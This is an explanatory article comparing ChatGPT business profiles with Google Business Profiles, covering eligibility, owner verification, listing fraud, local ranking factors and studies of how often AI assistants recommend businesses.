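# ChatGPT business profiles as a challenge to Google Business Profiles

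## What business profiles are and what OpenAI launched

A business profile is a page about a shop, restaurant, tradesperson or other business that an online platform shows to people looking for one. The owner can usually claim the page, or take control of it, by proving a connection to the business, and can then correct the opening hours, add photographs or reply to reviews. The best-known example is the Google Business Profile, a free listing on Google Search and Google Maps. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI, which makes the chat assistant ChatGPT, began letting businesses claim and manage profiles inside ChatGPT. Several news outlets called this a challenge to Google.

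### Google's free listing

A Google Business Profile lists a business's hours, phone number, website and location. Depending on the type of business, the location can be a street address, a service area or a marker on the map, so a plumber who works out of a van can have a profile. Owners can also post photos and videos, and collect and reply to customer reviews.

Google shows a business's profile both to people who search for the business by name and to people who search for a category. A search for "shoe repair" typically brings up a map and a short list of nearby shops, each linked to its profile. A search for one shop's name brings up a box about that shop alone, which people in the trade call the Local Knowledge Panel. The box sits to the right of the results on a desktop computer, but on a phone other search features often break it up. Owners who claim a profile gain a lot of influence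 over the listing, but not full control. According to Whitespark's *what is a google business profile*, a guide from a Canadian local-search company, Google combines what the owner supplies with information from the business's own website and from third parties such as Maps users, review sites and sometimes Wikipedia.

Google doesn't charge for any of this, most likely because of advertising. Owners who update their listings help maintain Google's map for free, and correct hours and phone numbers bring people back to search again. Some of those owners later buy ads, to which they can attach what Google calls location assets, which show the business's name, address and phone number next to the ad.

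Google has renamed its business listings product several times and adopted the current name, Google Business Profile, in November 2021. Search Engine Roundtable's *Goodbye Google My Business & Hello Google Business Profile* (2021) listed the earlier names, with some uncertainty, as Google My Business (2014), Google+ Local (2012), Google Places (2010) and Google Local Business Center (2007 and earlier). It also expressed doubt that the new name would last, but Google still uses it five years later.

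With that change, Google also advised small businesses to manage their profiles directly on Search or Maps. Search Engine Land's *Google My Business now known as Google Business Profile* reported that owners could claim and verify a profile there too. Google renamed the older web interface Business Profile Manager and kept it mainly for companies with many locations.

### Asking a chat assistant for a business

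Suppose someone wants a dentist who opens on Saturdays and is patient with nervous children. On Google, they would usually search for nearby dentists, look at the map, and read the hours and reviews on four or five profiles until one seems to fit. In ChatGPT, they can put the whole request in one sentence. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. It searches the web when it needs current information, then writes a reply that may name one or more dentists and give reasons for each. If the person says the first one is too far away, ChatGPT revises its answer. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, describes ChatGPT as an alternative to searching Google and reading through links.

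A chat reply gives the user less to read, but the program has already chosen which businesses to include. If it names three dentists, the user doesn't see the ninth, whom they could have found by scrolling down a results page, and can't question why she ranked ninth. If the reply gives the wrong closing time, the sentence can still read fluently, with nothing to mark the time as doubtful. A map also shows how far apart the businesses are more clearly than prose does.

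Owners worry about being left out. Neely (2026), a Sydney-based adviser to companies, warned in *Business representation inside ChatGPT* that the customer "may never see a list of options". Neely has a point, but the contrast with Google is easy to overstate, because ChatGPT can list several businesses and shows some of them as locations, while Google's AI Mode answers in conversation. Neely also wrote that the agent increasingly completes the purchase, but the agents in the product OpenAI released in November cannot complete purchases or make bookings, according to Makhana Mornings' *Claiming a business in ChatGPT is not buying visibility* (2026), an article on a small Indian business site.

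### The launch of 10 November 2026

OpenAI released Businesses in ChatGPT in beta. When a business appears in an answer, users can open its ChatGPT business profile, whether or not the owner has claimed it. Owners claim and edit their profiles in Business Hub, where they can also supply a product feed (a file or connection that carries a retailer's products, prices and stock) and see aggregate figures on how people engage with the business. Verified companies get a blue check mark, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*. Business Agents are chatbots that each answer for one business in a separate, labelled conversation. For now, only eligible online sellers and online service firms in the United States can have one. Business Hub and Business Agents are both free at launch, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Launches Businesses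 In ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* put the potential audience at the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

Several reports of the launch repeated that last number, 1.2 billion. According to Sacra, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, had given it eight days earlier as ChatGPT's weekly active users, up from 1 billion. It is OpenAI's own figure and counts everyone who opens ChatGPT for any purpose, including drafting letters and fixing code. The share of them looking for a business is unknown.

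OpenAI's product page, *Businesses in ChatGPT*, invites owners to "shape how you show up", but says only that ChatGPT "may use" the information they provide. OpenAI's terms also let it draw on other sources, Makhana Mornings reported, and claiming a listing does not give the business exclusive control of it. In this respect OpenAI's profiles are much like Google's, which also combine the owner's information with information from other sources.

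### How the press described it

The strongest claim of rivalry came from Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, where Lacsina wrote in *ChatGPT takes on Google with new business profiles* that the launch puts OpenAI "in more direct competition with Google". Reason Why, a Spanish marketing publication, wrote in *OpenAI lanza perfiles de empresa en ChatGPT* that OpenAI was moving closer to Google's model, though consumers explore their options in conversation rather than in a list of results. TechCrunch made a milder comparison.

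Sterling (2026), a local search analyst, called the new profiles "conceptually similar" to Google's in *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs*, a column for Near Media. He coined the name "ChatGBP", a play on the usual abbreviation for Google Business Profile. He also likened Business Hub to a light version of Google Search Console, which shows website owners how their pages do in search. After going through the claiming process himself, he thought other businesses should probably do the same, but he found the data on offer "pretty thin".

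Other outlets covered the launch mostly without reference to Google. Constantin, writing for The Next Web, treated it as a further step into advertising, since a business can pay for an ad that leads to its agent. Moore's TechRadar headline, *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively* (2026), presented it as a help to shoppers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) related it to OpenAI's attempt to let people pay for goods inside ChatGPT, which the company had given up earlier in the year.

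These accounts largely agree that owners can claim a profile, edit it and see aggregate figures, and that some American firms can run an agent. Most of these details come from the same OpenAI announcement, so their repetition across several outlets is not independent confirmation. The checkout experiment has ended, which makes the service more similar to Google's. ChatGPT describes a business and then sends the customer to its website, roughly as a Google listing does. If it took payment, it would also compete with online shops and marketplaces.

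That ChatGPT business profiles compete with Google Business Profiles is an inference, and the reports offer little evidence for it beyond the products' similarity, which anyone can check by comparing what an owner can do on each. For the two to compete, people must ask ChatGPT for businesses they would otherwise have looked up on Google, or owners must shift time and money from one to the other. Lacsina wrote that users increasingly research products, compare services and seek recommendations in ChatGPT. That is the right kind of evidence, but Lacsina gave no figures and cited no business that had changed its habits.

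Neely instead argued from history that Google My Business went from an optional listing to something no local business could do without, and that platforms of this kind have each time turned a free listing into a paid channel. This is a forecast of where ChatGPT's profiles may go, but the parallel is looser than it sounds, because Google still charges nothing for the profile itself and only sells the advertising beside it. OpenAI has started with both a free profile and an agent that the business can sponsor.

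### Local discovery and online shopping

The comparison with Google conflates local discovery with online shopping. Local discovery is finding a shop, restaurant or service in a particular place, while online shopping is finding a product to buy over the internet, wherever the seller is. Someone choosing where to eat tonight needs to know how far away the restaurant is, whether the kitchen is still open and whether there is a table. Someone buying a kettle online cares about the price, delivery date and returns policy, but not the warehouse's location. Many businesses serve both kinds of customer, and their owners have to supply different facts for each.

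Google built its profile for local discovery and offers it to businesses with a "storefront or service area", which online-only sellers lack. Online retailers mostly send Google their product feeds through a separate service, Merchant Center. OpenAI serves both kinds of business with one product, and so far online sellers get more out of it. Product feeds are most useful to retailers with a catalogue. Merchants on Shopify, software that many online shops run on, can connect their stores through either Business Hub or Shopify's own controls, Kanchwala reported. The editable details Lacsina mentions are the website, the description, and the products and services, all of which would suit a mail-order firm, while Google's equivalent list starts with opening hours. Lacsina's example of a conversation with a Business Agent is about a product's features, its specifications and the return policy.

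Sterling wrote that profiles are open to both online and traditional local businesses, but Makhana Mornings reported that local stores and restaurants can for now claim only a US listing that already exists. The limit on Business Agents also excludes restaurants and hairdressers, even in the United States. The first version of the product is therefore closer to the shopping aid TechRadar described than to a new Google Maps. A florist in Ohio who ships dried flowers around the country may be able to supply a catalogue with live prices and set up an agent to answer questions about it, while one who sells only over the counter can claim her listing, if ChatGPT already has one, and correct what it says.

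## Who can claim a ChatGPT profile, and how

Owners claim a business in Business Hub, using an ordinary ChatGPT account. They must first show OpenAI that they control the business's phone, email, website or online shop, and then pass an identity check by an outside company. Whether they can start these checks depends on the kind of business and the country, which most of the launch coverage left out.

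### The steps of a claim

The most detailed instructions are in *How Crypto Companies Can Claim a ChatGPT Business Profile* (Stone, 2026), written for a cryptocurrency site that also sells promotion. This is a weak source, but most of its steps match *How to Claim Your Nonprofit's Business Profile on ChatGPT* (Nonprofit Tech for Good, 2026), an illustrated walk-through by Heather Mansfield, who set up a profile for her own website.

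The owner signs in and searches for the business by name. ChatGPT may already have a profile, because OpenAI assembles them from information around the web, including Google, Bing and Yelp, according to Nonprofit Tech for Good. If so, the owner selects it. If not, the owner of an eligible online business can add one by entering a website, mailing address, phone number and type of legal entity. Mansfield picked the category "Nonprofit Organization", and Business Hub saved her new profile as a draft. The account that claims a profile becomes its administrator, so Stone advises against using an employee's personal account.

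Next the owner proves control of the business. There are four ways to do this, though ChatGPT may not offer all of them to every business:

- entering a code that OpenAI sends to the business's phone
- entering a code that OpenAI sends to a business email address
- connecting the business's Shopify account
- adding a record to the website's DNS settings

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's public directory, which translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. Whoever controls a domain can edit its DNS entries, usually through the company that hosts the website or sold the name. One kind of entry, a TXT record, holds text. To confirm who controls a domain, OpenAI gives the owner a unique string of characters to paste into a new TXT record, then checks whether it is there. OpenAI also uses this technique for staff accounts, to confirm which company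 or school controls a domain.

The DNS method is the easiest to get wrong. Stone warns that many settings pages add the domain name automatically, so an owner who types the full name gets something like example.com.example.com, and the check fails. New records can also take a while to appear. A code sent by phone is simpler but weaker evidence, since anyone who answers the restaurant's phone can read it out. Fewer people can change a website's DNS settings, although in a small business the owner may not be one of them.

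OpenAI then reviews the claim and emails the owner when it is done. The last check is on the claimant, and Persona, an online identity verification company, carries it out for OpenAI. Persona asks for a government-issued document, such as a driving licence, and a photograph of the claimant. It may also ask for the business's registration papers or proof that the claimant can act for it, according to Stone. All this can be done on a phone by following a link or scanning a QR code. *How to claim your business in ChatGPT* (Komando, 2026) promises a 60-second setup, followed by the ID check. Mansfield says verifying both the organisation and its representative takes 20 to 30 minutes.

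Makhana Mornings reported that owners cannot publish changes, connect a product feed or see any figures until they pass the Persona check. Afterwards, they can edit and publish the profile, and give colleagues or an outside agency access.

OpenAI had already used Persona to screen customers against sanctions lists, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. Oddly, advertisers face a lighter check. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, they need to verify their business, with details such as a legal name, an address and a tax number, but not their identity. A shopkeeper therefore needs a passport or driving licence to change the description of her shop, but not to qualify to advertise in ChatGPT.

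### What the blue check mark means

Makhana Mornings reported that claiming a profile is not enough to earn the blue check mark. The mark therefore means that OpenAI accepted someone's evidence of control over the business and that Persona accepted that person's identity. It does not mean that anyone at OpenAI has visited the premises, checked a trade licence or confirmed the opening hours. It is also not a recommendation, and OpenAI does not promise verified businesses a higher place in ChatGPT's answers.

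Stone, whose field is cryptocurrency, writes that customers often ask ChatGPT whether an exchange is legitimate, and he recommends the verified profile as a way to separate real companies from copycats. It may well help with copycats, who would struggle to add a record to the real exchange's domain. But a dishonest exchange with its own name could pass both checks without lying about who runs it, because it has a website, an email address, a phone number and probably a director with a valid passport.

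OpenAI might still refuse such a company on other grounds. It has a separate policy on creating, claiming and managing profiles, listed in its *Terms & policies*. Customers would be unwise to read the check mark as a guarantee. OpenAI's *Service terms* offer beta services "as-is", with no warranty that they will be free of errors or become generally available.

### Which businesses are eligible

OpenAI has described eligibility in two ways. Its 10 November announcement opened claims to "any eligible business located where ChatGPT is available". ChatGPT is available in most of the world, so this seems to cover nearly every business. Most of the press repeated this broad version, including Kanchwala and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Business Profiles and Customer Agents to ChatGPT* (2026).

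The help article *Setting up your business on ChatGPT* gives a much narrower rule. Digital Royalty, a British software company, quoted it on 20 November: someone with an eligible online business "may see an option to add it", but "Local stores and restaurants can currently claim only an existing U.S. listing." Makhana Mornings had reported the same limit on 11 November, so it was not a mistake that OpenAI corrected after launch.

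The two statements are technically compatible, because OpenAI decides who is "eligible". The help article is the better guide for owners deciding whether to claim a profile, because it describes the options they will see. OpenAI says it will expand to more countries and kinds of business but has given no dates. Stone reports that owners who try to add a physical location may see a waitlist.

Nonprofit Tech for Good found that verification is available only in the United States, Canada, many countries in Europe and Asia, and a few in the Middle East and Africa. An organisation elsewhere can claim its profile but not update it.

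Google's rule is almost the opposite, since it excludes businesses that never meet customers in person. Google accepts the rest in most countries, and the owner can create a listing if none exists. The table shows how both companies' rules apply to five businesses.

| Business | Can it claim a ChatGPT business profile? | Can it claim a Google Business Profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Café in London | No | Yes |
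| Restaurant in Ohio | Yes, if ChatGPT already lists it | Yes |
| British online shop | Probably | No, unless customers can visit |
| US chain with several branches | Yes, for branches ChatGPT already lists | Yes, for every branch |
| Indian service firm | Possibly, if it works online | Yes, if it meets customers in person |

The London café may still have a ChatGPT profile, because OpenAI creates them without being asked, but the owner can't claim it. If the profile gives the wrong closing time, her best chance is probably to correct her own website and her Google and Yelp listings, then wait for ChatGPT to pick up the change. If she also sells coffee beans by post, she could try to register as an online business. However, OpenAI's published wording doesn't make clear how it treats a business with both a physical location and a web shop, and a profile for the shop might not give her control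 over the café's listing.

The restaurant in Ohio can claim a profile only if it already has a listing. It probably does if it has been open for years, but it may not if it opened last month. Without a listing, its owner, like the café's, can't claim a profile. On Google, she could create the missing listing herself.

ChatGPT is available in Britain, and Digital Royalty concluded that an eligible online business there should be able to claim a profile now. Google, however, would reject the British online shop unless it has something like a showroom with regular hours.

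Chains have more work to do on ChatGPT than on Google. According to Stone, claiming the main brand does not cover its other locations, so a company with 40 restaurants would apparently have to claim 40 listings. Google has long let companies with ten or more locations apply to verify them in bulk.

The Indian case is the least certain because "service firm" covers very different businesses. An accountant in Pune who serves clients through a website looks like an online business and could probably add a ChatGPT profile if OpenAI supports verification in India. A plumber in the same city has no store or restaurant, so the limit doesn't explicitly cover him, but he isn't an online business either and would probably be refused for now. The plumber easily qualifies for a Google profile, while the accountant qualifies only if she also meets clients in person.

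Outside the United States, the two companies' eligibility rules hardly overlap. Google accepts businesses that meet customers in person and OpenAI accepts those that serve customers through a website, so only firms that do both can expect to have a profile on each. This considerably weakens the claim of rivalry, at least from the owners' side, since a café owner in London or Mumbai has no ChatGPT profile to take up the time she now gives to Google. The two services do compete for the attention of restaurant and shop owners in the United States.

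### How Google verifies owners

Google also makes owners prove their connection to a business, but its methods focus on the physical location. In 2025 its help pages listed a phone call or text message, an email, a video recording, a live video call and a postcard with a code. Google decides which methods to offer based on the type of business, its region and the information already public about it, and sometimes requires more than one.

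The video is the most thorough check. In one continuous recording, the owner shows the surroundings, such as a street sign, then the business, with its signs, tools or stock. The owner must also do something only someone in charge could do, such as unlock the door or open the till. A plumber without premises can film his van and equipment.

Google does not ordinarily ask for a passport or driving licence. OpenAI's published methods include nothing like Google's video, so OpenAI learns more than Google about the person claiming the profile but less about the premises. This makes sense for online shops, which may have no premises worth filming. It suits restaurants less well, which may be one reason OpenAI has so far accepted only restaurants it already lists.

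### What an owner can edit

Google lets owners edit nearly every basic fact on the listing, including the business's name, category and holiday hours. They can also add products, services, menus, and details such as wheelchair access. Google reviews the changes and may reject them.

Reports conflict on what owners can edit in a ChatGPT profile. Nonprofit Tech for Good found that a verified owner could change only the profile picture, the cover image and the "About" text. Komando wrote that owners can fix their hours and contact details. Stone tells owners to check the name, category, services, area, website and phone number before they publish. OpenAI's product page refers only to "key details".

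Mansfield's account deserves the most weight for organisations like hers, because she describes the editing options in a profile she set up herself. It may not hold for others, since her site has no physical shop and so no opening hours to correct. OpenAI could well show a restaurant in Ohio more fields than an online publisher. Owners also enter an address and phone number when they add a business, so some of the advice may refer to that form and not to later edits.

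What owners can edit matters most for local businesses. Komando's headline warns owners to claim their profile before ChatGPT tells customers they are open on Sundays, an error a restaurant would want to fix. If owners can change only a picture and a paragraph of text, a ChatGPT profile is much more limited than Google's. An owner in Ohio can claim her listing to find out what she can change, but she will have to show her driving licence before she can publish a correction.

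### Fake and hijacked listings

Google's free listings attracted fraud because they were worth money. *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 100,000 listings that Google had suspended for abuse. About four in ten were for trades that come to the customer, such as locksmiths and plumbers, so the listed shop didn't have to exist. A customer calls what looks like a nearby locksmith but reaches a distant call centre, which sends an unaccredited contractor who may demand far more than the quoted price. Google relied heavily on postcards to verify listings at the time, and fraudsters got past this check with rented mailboxes and cheap internet phone numbers.

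Roughly one in ten of the suspended listings belonged to a real business, often a hotel or restaurant, that a stranger had claimed. The stranger replaced the website link with one that earned a referral fee, so the business paid for customers who were already looking for it. The study covers only abuse that Google caught, so it cannot show how common such listings were across the map.

Fake profiles have remained a problem for Google, which said it removed or blocked about 12 million of them in 2023. In March 2025, Google sued over a network of more than 10,000 fake listings, which it had traced after a Texas business complained that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it.

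OpenAI's checks would stop some of this. The Persona check makes fake profiles harder to mass-produce, because a fraudster can rent hundreds of mailboxes but needs a real person's document and face to publish changes. When OpenAI introduced ID checks for organisations that build software on its models, it let each document verify only one organisation every 90 days, Biometric Update reported. A similar limit in Business Hub would make large networks of fake profiles expensive, but it would also inconvenience an honest owner with three companies. OpenAI's refusal to let local businesses add new listings, which shuts out the London café, also blocks the imaginary locksmith's most direct route.

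The risk of hijacking is harder to judge. To claim a hotel's profile, a stranger has to get a code from its phone or email, or get into its domain settings or Shopify account, and then give Persona his own identity details. That should deter most people. The weak point is that OpenAI builds profiles partly from other sites' listings, and Stone says the phone and email methods are quickest when the owner's details match the public listing. If a fraudster has already put his own phone number on the hotel's Google listing, and OpenAI has copied it, the code could go to him. Nobody has reported such a case in ChatGPT. The human review might catch it, or Persona might ask for proof that he can act for the hotel.

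Neither check would show that a locksmith has a workshop at the address on his profile, but Google's video can. Fake businesses may also appear in ChatGPT without anyone claiming them, if OpenAI copies them from a map or directory that lists them as real.

The ID check also creates a risk for honest owners. Stone expects criminals to send messages warning that a ChatGPT listing faces suspension and asking the owner to "re-verify" through a link. He cites no actual cases, but the prediction is plausible. In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission sued a Florida company over automated calls that threatened small businesses with removal from Google's results unless they paid. A fake ChatGPT message could do more harm, because the genuine process asks owners to follow a link and photograph an identity document. A convincing copy would collect what a thief needs to impersonate the owner elsewhere,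 perhaps including at Persona.

Stone advises ignoring links in such messages and opening Business Hub by typing chatgpt.com into the browser. OpenAI also has a help article listing its genuine websites, email domains and phone numbers.

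## How ChatGPT and Google choose which businesses to show

An owner who passes OpenAI's checks can correct at least some of what ChatGPT tells people about her business. Claiming a profile probably does much less to get the business mentioned when someone asks ChatGPT for a restaurant nearby.

A business owner wants ChatGPT to find her business, give the right facts about it, and recommend it over its rivals. She can get one of these without the others. ChatGPT may find a restaurant but give the wrong closing time, or it may never mention a restaurant with an accurate listing because it recommends others nearby.

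Claiming a profile mainly helps a business get its facts right. Local businesses still generally can't add a listing that ChatGPT lacks, but by 1 December OpenAI had stopped limiting claims to American listings. Owners elsewhere could claim some existing listings with a phone number or website domain, according to RecoRadar's *Should we claim ChatGPT Business Hub for our local clients* (2026), a post from a company that sells software for tracking AI answers. The owner of the London café may therefore be able to claim her listing, if ChatGPT has one and offers her either method.

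OpenAI states in its help article that claiming a profile "doesn't change its visibility in ChatGPT". Sterling noted that OpenAI guarantees neither ranking nor appearance, but he suspected "there will be some improved visibility" anyway. Both could be right, because the claim itself may do nothing while the details an owner publishes afterwards could help ChatGPT match the business to more questions. For example, if a plumber adds that he repairs tankless water heaters, ChatGPT might be more likely to recommend him to someone whose tankless heater has failed.

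Nobody seems to have tested whether claiming a profile improves a business's position in ChatGPT's answers. Sterling was writing less than two weeks after the launch, and Map Observer's *ChatGPT Business Profile* (2026) also gives no data for its advice to expect corrected facts rather than a better position. A fair test would be to claim a random half of a few hundred unclaimed listings and ask ChatGPT the same customer questions many times before and after. OpenAI could do this easily, but an outsider would need a few hundred owners willing to verify their identities with Persona using their passports.

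### What Google publishes about local ranking

For years, Google has explained its local results by three factors: relevance, distance and prominence. Relevance is how well a profile matches the search. Distance is how far the business is from the place named in the search, or from the searcher's estimated location if no place is named. Prominence is how well known the business is, which Google estimates partly from links on other websites and the number and score of its reviews. Google keeps the weight of each factor secret, and it says nobody can pay for a better position in the unpaid local results.

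The factors trade off, so a shop across town can rank above a closer one if it is more likely to have what the person wants. Owners have the most control over relevance, since they choose the category and list the services. They can't do much about distance without moving. Prominence builds slowly and favours businesses that have collected reviews for years.

Opening hours also affect a business's place in Google's local results. In late 2023 Joy Hawkins, a local-search consultant, noticed businesses dropping in those results while they were closed. Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, confirmed that Google had long considered whether a business was open and had recently given this more weight in searches that don't name a particular business. An owner who enters the wrong hours on Google can therefore lose her place in the results as well as annoy her customers. Nobody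 has established that accurate information also makes ChatGPT more likely to recommend a business.

Businesses have a reason to buy fake reviews because reviews affect both the ranking and the customer's decision. Google said it blocked or removed more than 170 million reviews that broke its rules in 2023, and the US Federal Trade Commission banned the buying and selling of fake reviews in 2024.

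### Where ChatGPT gets its local information

OpenAI has described ChatGPT's sources but has published much less about how it chooses among the businesses it finds there.

ChatGPT finds businesses mainly through web search. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, it said the product relied on outside search providers and on material supplied directly by partners, including data providers for categories such as maps. In a 2025 version of its guide to ChatGPT search, OpenAI named Microsoft's Bing as a search provider and said that ChatGPT rewrites a user's question before sending it on. If ChatGPT remembers that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may turn a question about nearby restaurants into a search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. It may also send the user's approximate location, which it estimates from the internet connection.

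The November launch added product feeds and what owners enter in Business Hub, though OpenAI doesn't commit itself to using either.

Public listings supply much of the rest. Before owners could claim a profile, ChatGPT already showed a detailed panel about a business when a user clicked its name or map marker. Stan Ventures, a search marketing firm, reported that early tests suggested the panels might closely mirror Google Business Profile data. This was a guess based on appearances. If it is right, OpenAI is competing with Google partly by using information that owners gave to Google.

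SOCi's *2026 Local Visibility Index* (2026) gives the one published estimate of which sources AI assistants cite for local questions. Google Maps accounted for 32.5% of citations, businesses' own websites for 23.1%, Yelp for 10.5%, Facebook for 7.6% and specialist sites for the remaining 26.3%. SOCi, which sells software for managing listings and reviews, pooled results from several assistants, including Google's Gemini, which takes its local data from Google Maps. ChatGPT's reliance on Google Maps could therefore be far lower than a third. Citations also don't show everything an assistant used, since it can draw on a page without linking to it.

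In its statements about the launch, OpenAI doesn't explain which source ChatGPT uses when a profile and a directory give different hours, or whether ChatGPT treats verified businesses differently when it compares candidates. OpenAI also doesn't explain how much reviews count, or whose reviews ChatGPT considers.

### One request in both systems

Suppose a pipe bursts in Wooster, Ohio, at seven on a Sunday evening, and the householder types "plumber open now in Wooster, Ohio" into Google. Google treats this as a search for a local service in Wooster. It looks for plumbing profiles with an address or service area there and checks their listed hours to see which businesses should be open. Prominence then helps a plumber with 300 good reviews rank above one with six. The householder sees a map and three plumbers with their ratings, hours and phone numbers, perhaps below some ads, and can open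 a longer list. Google doesn't reveal exactly how these steps fit together, but each uses a factor it has described publicly.

In ChatGPT, the same words probably start a web search. ChatGPT may first rewrite them, for example as "24-hour emergency plumber Wooster Ohio", and may search for more than one version. It gets back a mix of plumbers' websites, directory pages and map listings. If one of the plumbers has claimed his profile, ChatGPT may also use what he entered there. The language model then writes an answer that names a few plumbers and gives a reason for each. The householder can open their profiles or ask ChatGPT which of them charges extra on Sundays.

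Outsiders can't tell how ChatGPT narrows the search results to those few names. It may largely follow the search provider's order, favor plumbers whose websites mention burst pipes, or simply repeat a directory's list of the ten best plumbers in Wooster. OpenAI hasn't published enough to settle which, and the method could differ from one request to the next.

It is also harder for a system that reads web pages to tell whether a business is open now. Google has a field for opening hours, which it compares with the current time. A plumber's website may promise "24/7 service" as a slogan, and a model that reads the page could treat that as his actual hours. Google's field can be wrong too, since a plumber can list himself as open all night and not answer the phone.

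The two systems could easily favour different plumbers. A plumber with hundreds of Google reviews and no website should do well on Google, but his visibility in ChatGPT depends on whether its sources include those reviews. Another with few reviews but a detailed website, with a page for each kind of repair, gives ChatGPT more information to use. The first plumber might want to supply the missing information by claiming a ChatGPT business profile. Stone reads OpenAI's rules as excluding him for now, while RecoRadar assumes that plumbers can claim their profiles.

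### How often assistants name a business

The most widely quoted figures on this come from SOCi, which has an interest in making chains worry about their visibility. In a study published in January 2026, it sampled about 350,000 American locations belonging to 2,751 companies, mostly chains with 50 or more branches. The companies were in retail, food, local services, financial services and property management. For each kind of business in each area, SOCi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity to recommend ten businesses. A branch counted as recommended if it was among the first five. For comparison, SOCi checked how often branches appeared in Google's "3-Pack", the three businesses that Google shows with the map.

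| Industry | In Google's top three | Recommended by ChatGPT | Recommended by Gemini | Recommended by Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 49.5% | 10.2% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| Restaurants | 24.3% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Financial services | 44.0% | 3.1% | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| All five industries | 35.9% | 1.2% | 11.0% | 7.4% |

SOCi's headline finding is that visibility in ChatGPT is 30 times harder to achieve than a high position on Google, which is roughly the ratio of Google's 35.9% to ChatGPT's 1.2%. This is hard to accept because ChatGPT's overall rate of 1.2% is below its rate in all three industries that SOCi reports separately. The average could be that low only if ChatGPT almost never recommended local-service firms and property managers, and if those two industries carried more than 60% of the weight. SOCi doesn't explain the discrepancy. ChatGPT was about five times as selective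 as Google for shops and restaurants, and 14 times as selective for financial firms.

The percentages are also low partly because the lists are short. If a city has 200 dentists, any list of five leaves out 97.5% of them, and Google's top three leaves out 98.5%. A dentist cares whether ChatGPT's list is harder to get onto than Google's, which depends as much on the list's length as on how businesses are chosen. SOCi asked for ten names, which is more than most people would want, and counted five.

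SOCi's *The Factors Driving AI Visibility* reports a much smaller gap. Assistants recommended chain branches 17.6% of the time on average, while the branches appeared in Google's top three 23.6% of the time, a rate about a third higher. In the 2026 index, the three assistants averaged 6.5%, and Google's rate was more than five times that. The assistants or the questions may have changed between the two studies. *The Factors Driving AI Visibility* also found a slight preference for small businesses over chains.

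EIN Presswire's *AI Search Recommends Only 1.2% of Local Businesses, the Rest Are Invisible* (2026), a press release promoting a free checking tool, later misreported the 1.2% figure as the share of all local businesses that ChatGPT recommends. The index covers companies with 50 or more locations, according to the summary in Near Media's *Local AI Study, AI Mode Onramp, G-Queries Down, Squandered Tech Trust*, so the figure is of little use to an independent restaurant.

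The evidence for individual local businesses is thinner still. RecoRadar ran 15 audits in October 2026 and found that ChatGPT named the audited business in 40 of 90 answers, or 44%. In 8 of the 15 audits, another business came up more often than the audited one. The sample is very small, and owners who seek out an audit are unlikely to be typical. The difference between 1.2% and 44% mostly shows how much such figures depend on which businesses a company checks and what it asks.

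### Reviews and ratings

A business with middling reviews can still rank well on Google if it is close by, but SOCi argues that AI assistants recommend only businesses with good reviews. As evidence, it reports that the businesses ChatGPT recommended averaged 4.3 stars.

ChatGPT's choices averaged 4.3 stars, only a tenth of a star above the average Google rating of 4.2 across SOCi's whole sample. Gemini's averaged 3.9, below the sample average. These averages are weak evidence that assistants filter by rating. Assistants could still exclude businesses below, say, 3.5 stars without moving the average much, but SOCi would have to publish the distribution of ratings to show that.

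Which site's reviews an assistant uses may matter more. In SOCi's sample, the average location had 137 reviews and a 4.2 rating on Google, but only about 12 reviews and a 3.2 rating on Yelp. An assistant that relied on Yelp would therefore use a rating a full star lower for the same branch. Companies also replied to 47% of their Google reviews but only 3% of their Yelp reviews, so most have been maintaining their Google listings and neglecting one that ChatGPT may use. An owner who wants to improve her position in ChatGPT could reasonably start with Yelp, though she would be acting on a plausible guess.

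### Wrong addresses and hours

A claimed profile should help most with accuracy. SOCi rated only 68.3% of the business profiles it got from ChatGPT as accurate, and 68.0% of Perplexity's. The errors included wrong addresses, opening hours and contact details.

Gemini's score of 100% is almost meaningless as a measure of accuracy, because SOCi checked answers against Google Maps, which is also where Gemini gets its local data. Errors in Google's listings would not have lowered its score. The method may also have been unfair to ChatGPT, which would have been marked wrong for giving correct information from a restaurant's website if the Google listing was out of date. Google's data on big chains is probably good, so most of the mismatches are likely to be real mistakes. Independent businesses update their listings less reliably, so a similar test of them would require phoning each business to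 check its details.

SOCi published the index ten months before owners could claim a ChatGPT business profile, so it gives a baseline. Repeating the exercise on claimed profiles would show whether OpenAI's new product works. Even if ChatGPT treats owners' entries as reliable, owners could benefit less than they hope if it displays the profile but doesn't use it to write answers. A customer could then read one closing time in the reply and another in the profile.

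SOCi's own case studies don't support its further claim that a business needs accurate data to be recommended at all. ChatGPT recommended 30.0% of the branches of Culver's, a hamburger chain, which is an exceptionally high share. Yet only 72.2% of the Culver's profiles in ChatGPT were accurate, compared with 69.0% for restaurants in general. Accurate data helps customers turn up at the right time, but the evidence that it also leads to recommendations is weak.

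### How far ChatGPT and Google agree

The retail chains that do best in local search are often not the ones that do best with AI assistants, so owners have reason to think about Google and ChatGPT separately. SOCi ranked chains by a score for ordinary local search and by another for AI assistants, and nine chains made the top 20 in both rankings. Sam's Club, Aldi and Target were on both lists, while Petco and Ulta Beauty were only on the search list and Costco was only on the AI list.

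The 45% overlap could be a sign of how closely the two lists are related, though SOCi presents it as a sign of how far they diverge. If SOCi had ranked only 200 retail chains, two random lists of 20 would share two names on average, and these shared nine. Both scores also combine several factors, including how complete a chain's profiles are and how customers rate it, so they don't directly measure which businesses people see, and the AI score combines three assistants. These figures therefore don't show what a pet shop owner in Fresno needs to know, which is whether ChatGPT and Google would send someone there to the same shop.

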